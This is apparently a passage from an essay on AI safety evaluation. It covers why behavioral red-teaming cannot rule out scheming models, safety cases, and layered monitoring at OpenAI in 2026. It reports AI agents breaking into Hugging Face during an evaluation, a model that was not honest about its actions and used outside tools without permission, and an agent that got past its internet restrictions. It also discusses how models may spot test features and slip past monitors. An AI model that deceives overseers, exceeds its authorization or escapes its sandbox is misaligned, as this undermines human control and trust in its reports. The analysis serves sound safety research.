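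A model is *scheming* if it pretends to be aligned while pursuing other goals. *Behavioral* red-teaming looks only at what a model does, not its internal workings. In 2024 Shlegeris argued in another Alignment Forum post that behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence that models aren't scheming.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the quality of the tests. Let $s$ be the probability, before any testing, that the model is scheming. Suppose that a scheming model mistakes each test for a real opportunity with independent probability $q$ and then misbehaves, while an honest model passes every test. If the model passes $n$ tests, the probability that it is scheming becomes

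$$\frac{s\,(1-q)^n}{s\,(1-q)^n + 1 - s}.$$

A developer might think a model has a 20% chance of scheming, then see it pass 1,000 tests. If $q$, the probability that a test would fool a scheming model, is one in 100, the chance of scheming falls to about one in 90,000. If $q$ is one in 10,000, it falls only to 18.4%. The test results are the same in both cases, so developers can interpret them only if they have an independent way to estimate $q$.

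More tests may not help, because $q$ is not really independent from one test to the next. If all the tests share some feature that the model recognizes, such as an artificial-looking file system, running ten times as many leaves the conclusion unchanged. A more capable model will probably also be better at spotting such features.

Shlegeris's and O'Gara's claims are compatible because they concern different threats. A company can learn a lot from red-teaming about whether outsiders can extract weapons instructions, but very little about whether its model is waiting for a chance to act on its own. Red-teaming can still uncover a scheming model if one of the tests fools it, but a clean record does not prove that a model is safe, and worst-case reliability requires such proof.

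### Safety cases in 2026

In 2026, after several recent failures that earlier tests had missed, OpenAI began asking for stronger evidence of safety before it continued training its most advanced models. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model built for long tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved the model's alignment and monitoring, and restored limited access. Fixing failures after they occur is Christiano's approach to low-stakes problems, and it is safe only if every failure is reversible.

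That month OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and was holding back its largest planned training run until it had more evidence of alignment. Classifiers now inspected the models' activations at every token and passed suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern. Staff were to pause any activity that had likely violated a critical security boundary unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Other safeguards would have to prevent irreversible acts that took only a few minutes, since these could be over before staff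 responded.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a *safety case*, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those already used in other industries with dangerous technology. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

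卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, published on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, gives further details. The safety case covers how OpenAI trains the model to be aligned, isolates it and monitors what it does. Someone outside the training team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the team has to answer. Senior leaders responsible for research and safety then review the case, and each can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time. Developers also have to track whether the model recognizes that it is being tested and changes its behavior. Tracking this addresses the problem Shlegeris raised but does not solve it.

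These requirements are strict about procedure but permit some failures. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. "Acceptably safe" allows some remaining risk, and "in a given context" means that a model can be unreliable on some inputs if its surroundings keep it from doing serious harm. Redwood's worst-case reliability goal, by contrast, required the filtered system itself to avoid catastrophe on every input.

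OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, in late September. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the new model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. According to Jain, it was not always honest about what it had done. It also did poorly on what OpenAI calls *scope authorization*, because it continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

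OpenAI gave up a product launch over this, so the standard clearly had some effect on its decisions. But OpenAI was comparing the model with an earlier one it had already released, and "higher levels of deception" implies that the earlier model was also deceptive to some degree. A zero-failure standard would have blocked both models. OpenAI hoped to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning, so it treated the failures as correctable with more training. Whether this amounts to the serious rework that Christiano wanted after any near miss depends on how much OpenAI changes before the next run.

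By November, OpenAI was describing its approach as layers of safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that if one safeguard fails, others should prevent the harm, limit it or raise an alarm. The layers help less if the safeguards tend to fail together. Suppose a model escapes its sandbox (the isolated environment where it runs) in one attempt in 1,000, and a monitor misses one bad action in 100. If the failures are independent, one attempt in 100,000 gets past both. If the attempts clever enough to escape also fool the monitor half the time, the figure is one in 2,000. A safety case therefore needs evidence about how the safeguards fail in combination, which testing each one separately cannot provide.

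One part of this system comes closer to the old goal of worst-case reliability. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. Like the search Christiano proposed, this one looks for any failure, but it tests the sandbox instead of the model's behavior. A computer can detect when a model reaches the internet, so the search avoids the human labeling that slowed Redwood down. OpenAI has had trouble meeting even this narrower standard. In September an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, and OpenAI paused training on its most capable models.
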